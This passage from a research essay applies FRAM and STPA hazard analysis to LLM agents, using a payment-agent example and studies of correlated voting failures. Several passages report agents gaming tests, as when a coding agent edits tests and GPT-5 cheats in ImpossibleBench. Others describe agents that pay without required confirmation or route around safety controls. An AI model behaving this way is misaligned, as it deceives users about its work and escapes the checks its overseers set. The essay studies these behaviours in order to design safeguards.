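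The defender can add that human performance is noisy too. Leveson asks how a driver who daydreams and fails to notice that the car in front has stopped could be making an approximate adjustment. If noise doesn't stop analysts from using FRAM for people, the argument goes, it shouldn't stop them from using it for agents. The method's history also offers some support, since Hollnagel (2006) presented functional resonance as derived from stochastic resonance, which depends on random noise.

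Much of this is correct. When a single output passes to a single recipient, only the output matters. A payment tool that refuses unconfirmed payments also works whichever of the three sources produced the attempt, at least until an improvising agent finds another way to pay. But the output alone is not enough for FRAM's last steps, in which the analyst has to predict how the variability of several functions will combine and then decide whether to damp it or encourage it.

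Suppose the payment agent handles 100 invoices a day and gives unclear results for 10% of them, which a clerk has to sort out. She can deal with 15 a day. If the unclear results are random and independent, she receives 10 a day on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and gets more than 15 on only about 4% of days, so she can absorb the variation. Now suppose the agent gives unclear results only when the matching service is down, which happens on one day in ten and affects every invoice that day. The overall rate is still 10%, but on the day of an outage she receives 100, finishes 15, and needs another six working days to clear the rest, which makes payments late.

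The calculation for random results assumes that the agent handles each invoice independently. If it carries notes from one invoice to the next, it could repeat an early random choice on later invoices, and the unclear results would cluster even without an outage. *ReLiveGym* (2026), a test of agents over weeks of replayed events, reports that persistent behaviours can produce large differences between runs even when a task has many scored events. It treats these differences as a challenge of long tasks, not as noise in the evaluation.

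An analyst needs to know the causes of variability to draw a FRAM diagram, even if the finished diagram omits them. FRAM does let the analyst model the day of the outage separately. Hollnagel distinguishes potential variability, which might occur under various conditions, from actual variability, which the analyst expects under particular conditions, and he says to look for resonance only in actual variability. But an analyst who doesn't know that outages produce unclear results has no reason to model one. The handbook says that knowledge of internal and external variability should inform the estimate of how outputs will vary.

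The argument from human noise has a similar problem. In a passage that Leveson quotes, Hollnagel separates functional from stochastic resonance because people's adjustments are "purposive" and rely on a few recognisable shortcuts. An interviewer can ask a clerk about her shortcuts, but would learn little by asking when her attention will lapse. The noise in human work is therefore a reason to separate the causes of variability for people too. Patriarca (2020) traces FRAM's origins partly to the need to model the "mechanisms" behind everyday variability, which is hard to reconcile with treating its causes as unimportant.

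Regular behaviour alone doesn't show that an agent is adjusting. Yagubyan found that agents used similar sequences of tools in repeated runs, but nothing in the context had changed, so the agents had no new condition to adjust to, even though the sequences look rather like a stock of shortcuts.

### Whether to damp or encourage

The last step in *Introduction to FRAM*, choosing whether to damp or amplify variability, depends even more directly on what causes the variability. Misreading an order number because of a new layout has no benefit, so the company loses nothing by preventing it. But if the company prevents improvisation during an outage, it also loses the payments that improvising would have saved.

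Suppose 100 invoices arrive during an outage. If the agent may do its own matching, it pays 90 correctly and on time, pays 2 that it should have refused, and leaves 8 for a person to pay late. If the company blocks the agent, all 100 go out late. With a loss of £5,000 for each wrong payment and £40 for each late one:

allow the matching: 2 × £5,000 + 8 × £40 = £10,320

block it: 100 × £40 = £4,000.

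The company should block it. But if each late payment costs £150, allowing the agent to match costs £11,200 and blocking it costs £15,000. The company might encourage the improvisation and make it more accurate, for instance by telling the agent to check for duplicates. An analyst who knew only that payments varied during outages could not make this comparison. A general measure against variability might not help either, since lowering the temperature can make an agent improvise in every outage.

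Causes therefore matter more for predicting how variability combines and choosing a response than for describing a single handover. An analyst can start with outputs, as Hollnagel recommends, and then investigate causes for the functions whose variability could affect the result. This would be a modest change to FRAM, though analysts would lose the convenience of treating an agent as simply a very variable function.

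### Skilful adjustment towards a proxy goal

The hardest case to classify is an agent that adapts well to conditions but serves a proxy, such as passing a test, instead of the user's purpose. Carlucci and colleagues' STPA analysis groups about 250 loss scenarios into 35 general types, two of which resemble this case. In one, the agent's eagerness to complete the task outweighs a stop signal or the need for more information. In the other, a blocked agent finds an alternative path that may introduce vulnerabilities or defeat safety controls. Neither became a pattern in their FRAM analysis, although it includes "helpful" tendencies as a source of variability.

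A coding agent that edits a test it can't pass honestly meets the first two conditions, and it has changed its means. Whether it has kept the outcome acceptable depends on who is judging. Hollnagel presumably means an outcome that is acceptable to the organisation or the people it serves, not merely to whoever is doing the work.

The edited test also fails the condition about imprecision. The agent hit its target exactly, and the user's purpose is unmet because the agent aimed at something else, not because it was short of time or information. One practical check is therefore to give the agent more time and better information, which should bring an approximate adjustment closer to the user's purpose but may only help an agent pursuing a proxy satisfy that proxy more reliably.

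People do this too. A clerk with a monthly target for cleared invoices may pay a doubtful one on the last day of the month. If she relies on the target because cleared invoices are nearly always correct and she has no time to look further, she is making an ordinary efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. If she knows the invoice is wrong and pays it to raise her count, her decision is hard to call an approximate adjustment to the needs of the work. The contrast between doing one's best and optimising against the controls doesn't settle her case, because she may be doing her best to meet the wrong goal without trying to deceive anyone.

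Some agents that appear to pursue a proxy may only have had incomplete information about the goal. In Ozer and Nti's coding experiment, the cheating stopped once the prompt gave the specification priority over the tests. Before that, the request was ambiguous, and the agents were arguably making an approximate adjustment to it. This argument is much weaker for GPT-5 in ImpossibleBench, because GPT-5 often cheated on the large software tasks even under the strictest instructions.

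An analyst can therefore begin by stating the goal explicitly and rerunning the task. If the agent stops pursuing the proxy, the fault is most likely in the instructions, and FRAM's description of a performer coping with incomplete information fits reasonably well. If the agent keeps pursuing the proxy, its behaviour is still purposive adjustment, but the analyst should not assume that it is trying to achieve what the organisation needs. STPA may then suit the case better, because it lets the analyst identify when an action would be unsafe without assuming that the agent has good intentions.

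## How confusing the sources misleads a hazard analysis

Suppose a log shows that the payment agent released 1.8% of payments without confirmation from the matching service, but doesn't show why. An analyst who names the wrong cause may still report the right rate, but will probably misjudge how often the agent will fail after the company adds a second copy of the agent, a supplier changes its emails, or the matching service becomes less reliable.

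### Adjustment taken for noise

In this version of the example, the matching service is down in 2% of cases. During an outage, the agent compares the invoice with the order record itself and releases the payment in 90% of runs. When the service works, the agent never pays without confirmation. The overall rate of payment without confirmation is therefore 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8%. An analyst who sees only this total writes that the agent omits the confirmation at random in 1.8% of cases.

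To reduce the rate, the company runs three copies of the agent on every invoice and pays if at least two of them decide to. Let p be 0.018. If the copies failed independently, the vote would fail with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.00096, or about 0.10%.

But all three copies use the same service, so an outage affects them all at once. Their decisions are independent only given the outage. During an outage, at least two copies release the payment with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972, so the vote fails in 0.02 × 0.972 = 1.94% of cases. That is about twenty times the predicted rate and slightly higher than the rate for a single agent.

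Voting does harm here because it makes the copies' more common result even more common. If each copy fails in more than half of runs under some condition, the vote fails more often than a single copy would, and adding copies raises the failure rate further. Voting reduces failures when each copy fails in fewer than half of runs.

| Rule for paying | Predicted rate if copies fail independently | Actual rate |
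|---|---|---|
| One agent decides | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Two of three agree | 0.10% | 1.94% |
| Three of five agree | 0.006% | 1.98% |
| All three agree | 0.0006% | 1.46% |

The analyst's note also leaves out that the rate depends on how often outages occur. If outages rise from 2% to 20% of cases, the single agent's rate rises to 0.20 × 0.90 = 18% and the three-way vote's to 19.4%, although nobody has changed the agent. Someone who took 1.8% for a fixed property of the model would look for a fault in the model. Lowering the temperature to 0, an obvious remedy for noise, could raise the rate from 1.8% to 2%, because the agent might then pay in every outage.

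The mistake is easy to find if the log records whether the service was working. If failures were unrelated to outages, the chance that three failures on different days all happened during outages would be 0.02³, or eight in a million. Without that record, the analyst can run two copies of the agent on the same invoices. Both copies fail in 0.02 × 0.9² = 1.62% of cases, fifty times the 0.03% expected if their failures were independent.

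### Common-cause failure and correlated models

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, defines such events as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". Nuclear plant analysts therefore look for groups of components that one cause could disable together. According to guidance from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, the members of such a group are usually similar, for example in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Three copies of the payment agent are alike in all four respects, since they share a task, a model, its updates and its tools.

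A formula that He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, apply to groups of AI reviewers shows how copies can be independent given a cause and still fail together. Let Z record whether the service is down, and let F₁ and F₂ be 1 when the first and second copies fail and 0 otherwise. Then

Cov(F₁, F₂) = E[Cov(F₁, F₂ | Z)] + Cov(E[F₁ | Z], E[F₂ | Z]).

The first term on the right is zero because the copies draw their tokens separately. The second is 0.9² × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.0159. Dividing this by the variance of one copy's failures, 0.018 × 0.982, gives a correlation of 0.90. Using different random seeds keeps the first term at zero but does not change the second.

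*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) proposes running each small task several times and taking the most common answer. It explicitly assumes that errors are independent because the runs use different seeds and temperatures. If each call is wrong 5% of the time, then by the paper's formula thirteen votes are enough to meet the manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million. The paper reports reaching that figure on three business tasks, though demonstrating it directly would take almost 900,000 actions without an error.

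They also measured a correlation of about 0.08 between errors of different model families, and offer a second formula for correlated errors:

failure rate ≤ (1 − ρ) × (rate under independence) + ρ × p,

where ρ is the correlation. With ρ = 0.08 and p = 5%, the last term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 per million. Patel and colleagues conclude that the design could tolerate a correlation of 0.99, but solving their inequality for thirteen agents gives a limit of about 0.00005. Nor does the inequality hold in general. For the payment vote, it allows at most 1.63%, and the true rate is 1.94%. They do acknowledge that voting can't correct errors that all the agents share. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, use the same product, ρ times the error rate, as an example of a floor that no number of extra samples can lower.

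A simpler model uses a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that disable every copy at once. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to voting among three language models. Even with the beta factor at its maximum of 1, the model would give the payment vote a failure rate of 1.8%, which is slightly too low, because it cannot represent a condition under which each copy fails separately but often.

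Using models from different developers may not solve the company's problem, because those models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two large sets of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models in one set, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models in the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even from different developers. If the company picks the three best models, it may therefore get three that make similar mistakes.

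These figures measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Some of the agreement could also come from errors in the answer key, which would mark several models wrong for giving the same correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measures the effect on voting more directly. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

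In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that people had written separately to one specification. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that failures were strongly correlated among the 24 versions that failed at all. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this partly to programmers interpreting an ambiguous specification in the same way. Agents from three developers are in much the same position when they all receive the same vague instruction. Redundancy can still be worth having, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* cites later work in which several versions gave useful gains without being independent.

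Tunctürk and colleagues found less overlap in a small test. Three models read saved web pages about nine chemicals and listed the official hazard statements for each. A vote among the models corrected 36 of the 37 failures by single models, because the two weaker models failed on different chemicals. But of the seven chemicals with several hazard statements, one of these models failed on one and the other on three, so there was a 4/7 chance of no overlap even if their failures were unrelated. The vote also did not clearly beat the best model, which made no mistakes.

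When reviewers make the same mistake because they share a source of information, He and Yu recommend giving them separate sources rather than adding more reviewers. If approval takes two of three reviewers, one bad database can mislead three different models that all read it, while copies of one model with separate sources may approve something wrong only after two faults. He and Yu support this with proofs and simulations, and offer a set of 120 tasks for testing it on real models. The payment company could have one copy check the warehouse's delivery records instead of relying on the matching service.

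Different models can also help if they respond differently to the outage. If two of the three copies use models that pay in only 10% of outage runs, the vote fails in about 0.34% of cases. The company can learn whether its models differ this way only by testing each one during an outage.

### Context sensitivity taken for noise

Now suppose a tester runs the agent 1,000 times on one email in the old layout, and it sends the wrong order number ten times. The analyst writes: "Random error, 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 1.8%." For that email, this is correct. But if 10% of real emails have the new layout, and the agent fails on 40% of those, the rate in use is

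0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%.

With 10,000 runs of the old email, the interval would narrow to about 0.8% to 1.2% but still exclude the true rate, so the analyst would be more confident in a wrong estimate.

In the chemical test, the weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed in 30 of 70 runs on the seven chemicals with several hazard statements. Each chemical had ten runs, and all 30 failures came from three chemicals, so the model failed every time on those three and never on the other four. Trying again would not have helped, but an engineer who mistook the 43% failure rate for random variation might expect three attempts in a row to fail only 8% of the time.

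Tunctürk and colleagues recalculated their results by chemical because runs of the same input are not independent cases. The best model, GPT-5-mini, never failed, and its estimated failure rate ranged from 0.05% to 3.6% when they counted every run separately and from 0.4% to 33.5% when they counted by chemical. These ranges come from trying different starting assumptions, so they leave out sampling error. The three-model vote and the best model had seemed to differ in reliability, but their ranges overlapped after the recalculation.

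A standard formula from survey sampling gives a rough idea of how much repeated runs are worth. If a tester runs each of m contexts k times, and r is the intraclass correlation, the results tell as much about the overall rate as

mk / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent cases. With ten layouts, 100 runs of each and a correlation of 0.24, as in the earlier example with four layouts, 1,000 runs are worth about 40 cases. More layouts would help more than more runs, but even 20 randomly chosen layouts with no failures leave open the possibility that the agent fails on up to 14% of layouts.

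The analyst could spot the mistake if failures clustered by supplier, document type or template, or by applying the variance formula if the tester had run several layouts. The analyst also has to know how often each kind of input occurs in use, which Tunctürk and colleagues call the operational profile. They assumed a profile for their example, but a company can usually measure its own by counting its emails.

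### Noise taken for adjustment

The opposite error is to find a reason for something that happened by chance. Suppose the payment agent checks the list of past payments in 30% of runs, whatever the conditions. In one run, it checks the list and catches a duplicate invoice. The analyst reads the trajectory, notes that the supplier had sent two reminders that day, and writes in the FRAM model that the agent checks more carefully when a supplier presses for payment.

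An analyst can nearly always find such a reason in the working conditions. If the analyst considers ten conditions, each independently present on 30% of days, at least one will be present on 97% of days. FRAM may encourage the error, since analysts using it are supposed to look for the ways people adapt to their conditions.

The company may then treat the check as a sign of resilience and cancel its monthly search for duplicates. If 50 duplicates arrive in a year, the agent will catch about 15 and pay the other 35. Rerunning the agent from the saved state without the reminders would have shown that it checks just as often.

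Chance can also make a useless change look effective. Suppose the agent fails at random on 3% of invoices and handles 100 a week. After a week with seven failures, engineers add the sentence "Take particular care with order numbers" to its instructions. Even if the sentence has no effect, there is about a 97% chance that the next week will have fewer than seven failures, because seven is unusually high for this failure rate. The engineers are likely to conclude that the new sentence worked.

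*CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, contains an unusually clear test of this. One agent ranks 30 candidate diseases for each patient, then three more agents add a verdict on the top candidate, a suggested follow-up and a written summary. Chen reran the system on 624 patients, removing one of the three later agents each time and using two lengths of candidate list, making six comparisons. None of the removed agents can affect the ranking, so the share of patients whose correct disease came first should have stayed the same.

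The share of patients whose correct disease was ranked first changed by between 0.2 and 2.4 percentage points across the comparisons. The largest change came from removing the agent that writes the summary, which seemed to put the correct disease first for about 15 more patients. This difference arose because the ranking agent had run again at a temperature of 0.3 and produced different scores. A researcher who overlooked this could easily have reported the p-value of 0.063 as a promising result and explained that the summary somehow interfered with the diagnosis. For one of the comparisons, Chen checked all 57 patients whose result had changed, and the ranking agent's scores had changed for every one.

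Chen recommends rerunning the unchanged system to see how much its results vary, and checking whether the removed component can affect the measured result. Checking this takes almost no effort, because it requires only a diagram of the system. Rerunning the system matters more for agents in which every component can affect every other, because the diagram won't rule out any effects.

### Context sensitivity taken for adjustment

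An agent may seem to recover from an obstacle when it is only responding to familiar words. Suppose engineers simulate an outage with the message "Service unavailable, invoice requires manual review", and the agent sends the invoice to a person in 190 of 200 runs. An analyst writes that the agent "finds a safe alternative when the matching service fails" and credits it with preventing 95% of improper payments during outages.

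In use, only 40% of outages produce this message. The others produce a numeric code or an empty reply, and the agent then sends the invoice to a person in just 20% of runs. The overall rate of safe recovery is

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 20% = 50%.

If the company has meanwhile decided that the payment tool doesn't need its own block, the outcome in half of all outages depends on what else the agent does.

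Two tests from the three-stage procedure would reveal the mistake. In the first, the tester keeps the outage and changes the message. In the second, the tester keeps the words "requires manual review" but puts them in a message that also confirms the order. An agent that still sends the confirmed invoice to a person in the second test is probably reacting to the phrase. The repair may be as simple as having the program around the tool convert every failure into the message that worked in testing, so that the agent never sees the numeric code or the empty reply.

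An average over several kinds of case can hide the same limitation. In Chen's main experiment, adding the ranking agent raised the share of patients whose correct disease was ranked first by 12.6 percentage points. Nearly all the gain came from one collection of metabolic cases, where the share rose by 20.5 points. In the other three collections it rose by between 1.1 and 3.0 points, which could be due to chance. Someone who read only the average might expect the agent to improve diagnosis of autoimmune diseases too, but the results give little support for that.

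A test can also rely on the same data as the system it tests. Chen's follow-up agent suggests which symptom to look for next, using a database of diseases and their typical symptoms. If the test had counted a suggestion as correct whenever that database linked the symptom to the patient's disease, 17.3% of suggestions would have passed. When Chen hid two of each patient's recorded symptoms and checked whether the agent asked for either one, it did so 0.6% of the time. Some patients may have had symptoms that nobody recorded, so 0.6% is a minimum, but random suggestions did at least as well. The payment company would make the same kind of mistake if it checked its agent's improvised matches against the order record the agent used to make them.

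### Entering each source in STPA and FRAM

In STPA, the source belongs in the loss scenario, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes as the reason for an unsafe control action. An unsafe action such as "the agent releases the payment when the matching service has not confirmed the order for this invoice" therefore needs at least one scenario for each of the three sources. In FRAM, the source belongs in the description of how a function's output varies and under what conditions.

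| Source | STPA loss scenario | FRAM entry | Evidence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | The service rejects the order, but a sampling draw produces a payment call | "To release the payment": internal variability, at a steady rate under fixed conditions | Repeated runs from one saved state | Block in the payment tool; voting if failures are independent |
| Context sensitivity | The email quotes two order numbers, the agent sends the earlier one, and the service confirms the wrong order | "To read the invoice": imprecise output for some layouts, because of coupling with the supplier's email | Several runs of each of many layouts | Fixed input format; a check that the confirmed order matches the invoice |
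| Purposive adjustment | The service is down, and the agent does the comparison itself and pays | "To release the payment": the agent acts without a precondition when the service gives no answer | Runs with and without the outage, and with a different working route | Block in the payment tool, with an approved route to a person |

One safeguard may not cover all of these scenarios. A payment tool that blocks payment until the service has confirmed an order would stop the random payment call and the improvised payment, but not the payment for the wrong order, because the service did confirm an order. To stop that payment, the tool has to compare the confirmed order number with the invoice, and preferably get that order number from somewhere other than the agent.

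STPA offers some protection against a wrong label, since analysts list unsafe actions whether or not they seem likely. The danger comes later, if an analyst describes the scenario only as "the model makes an error", because that description fits all three rows of the table and doesn't show which safeguard is needed.

Analysts also turn hazards into constraints. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), for example, turns the hazard that an agent sends sensitive data to outsiders into the rule that it must not do so. For the payment agent, the basic constraint is that it must not release a payment without confirmation. The adjustment scenario requires a second rule, that the agent must hold the invoice and tell a person if the service is down. Without this rule, the agent still has an unpaid invoice and no acceptable way to deal with it, and may look for another way to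 pay. In the experiment with impossible coding tasks, letting agents flag a task and stop greatly reduced cheating in some models.

A FRAM entry needs a note about conditions, because "imprecise" or "too early" could describe variability from any of the sources. A useful note might read: "Service down: pays without confirmation in 90% of 100 runs. Service working: no such payment in 300 runs." Another analyst can then tell that the rate depends on outages, that it was high during one, and that a rate of up to 1% remains possible when the service works. The analyst also has reason to model the day of an outage separately when looking for resonance. For a purposive adjustment, the note should also record whether the company wants to damp the variability or encourage it.

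### Mixed cases

Many failures have more than one source. In the payment example, an analyst should record both the outage and the sampling that lets 10% of outage runs avoid an improper payment. Recording only "caused by outages" would suggest that every outage leads to an improper payment, and recording only "random" would lead to the same mistaken prediction of 0.10%.

Wording can also affect how often an agent makes an adjustment. Suppose that during an outage the agent looks for another way to pay in 90% of runs when the error message reads "Service unavailable" and in 60% when it is a numeric code. The outage is still the reason for the adjustment, so the analyst can enter one scenario with a rate for each message. Switching to the numeric code would reduce improper payments by a third, but the payment tool would still need a block.

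In the chemical test, the only failure of the vote also had two sources. The Qwen model left out a hazard statement for acetone, as it did in all ten runs on that page. In nine of those runs, the other two models outvoted it. In the tenth, a server error stopped Gemini from answering, and the voting program required the two remaining models to agree. They didn't, so the vote dropped the statement. Repeating the test would show a failure in one run out of ten, which looks like noise, but Qwen's omission was predictable and only the server error varied.

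Tunctürk and colleagues had not included this two-model fallback in their reliability model. They recommend testing the answer-combining rule like any other component, including what it does when a model is missing. An STPA analyst could enter the case as a scenario about the voting program: "One model gives no answer, and the program drops a statement because the remaining two disagree." A safer program would send the page to a person for review, or at least retry the missing model.

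### When the source is unknown

An analyst often has only a few logged failures and cannot rerun them. The analysis should then record the source as "not established" and give the observed rate, the known conditions and the test that would identify the source. The entry for the payment agent might read: "The agent paid without confirmation in 18 of 1,000 cases. The log does not record the state of the service. The test is to rerun the agent from a saved state with the service working and with it down." Carlucci and colleagues similarly turn each unknown in their analysis into a specific request for disclosure.

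Until someone runs the test, the analyst shouldn't rely on any assumption that makes the system look safer. This means not assuming that copies fail independently, that the rate will stay the same under new conditions, or that a recovery seen once will happen again.

We can still limit how often a vote could fail. Suppose each of three copies fails in a share p of cases, and let V be the share in which at least two fail. The average number of failing copies per case is 3p, which must be at least 2V, so V is at most 1.5p. With p = 1.8%, the vote fails in at most 2.7% of cases, whatever the source of the failures. The actual 1.94% is within this limit, and the 0.10% expected under independence is far below it. But the limit holds only while p stays the same. If outages rise to 20% of cases, p becomes 18% and the limit 27%.

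Analysts can also be too cautious. The NRC warns that uncertainty about common causes can lead them to overestimate those causes and so distort decisions about risk. A company that treated every odd file note as a possible common-cause failure would spend its testing budget on wording. It should first investigate the cases where a wrong label would change the safeguard. If the company can install a block that compares the confirmed order with the invoice, it can do so before learning why the agent sometimes tries to pay. It does need to know why before relying on a vote or on the agent's own recovery.

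*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) advises organisations to combine several kinds of evidence and to test in stages that gradually increase the possible harm. It lists "monoculture collapse", in which agents that use similar models fail on the same inputs, among the risks to look for. The payment company could start with simulated payments, then allow small real ones, and raise the limit later. It should also switch off the matching service on purpose at each stage, because a trial of 100 invoices might not include an outage. The chance of that would be 13% if outages affected invoices independently, and it is probably higher because real outages tend to last for hours.
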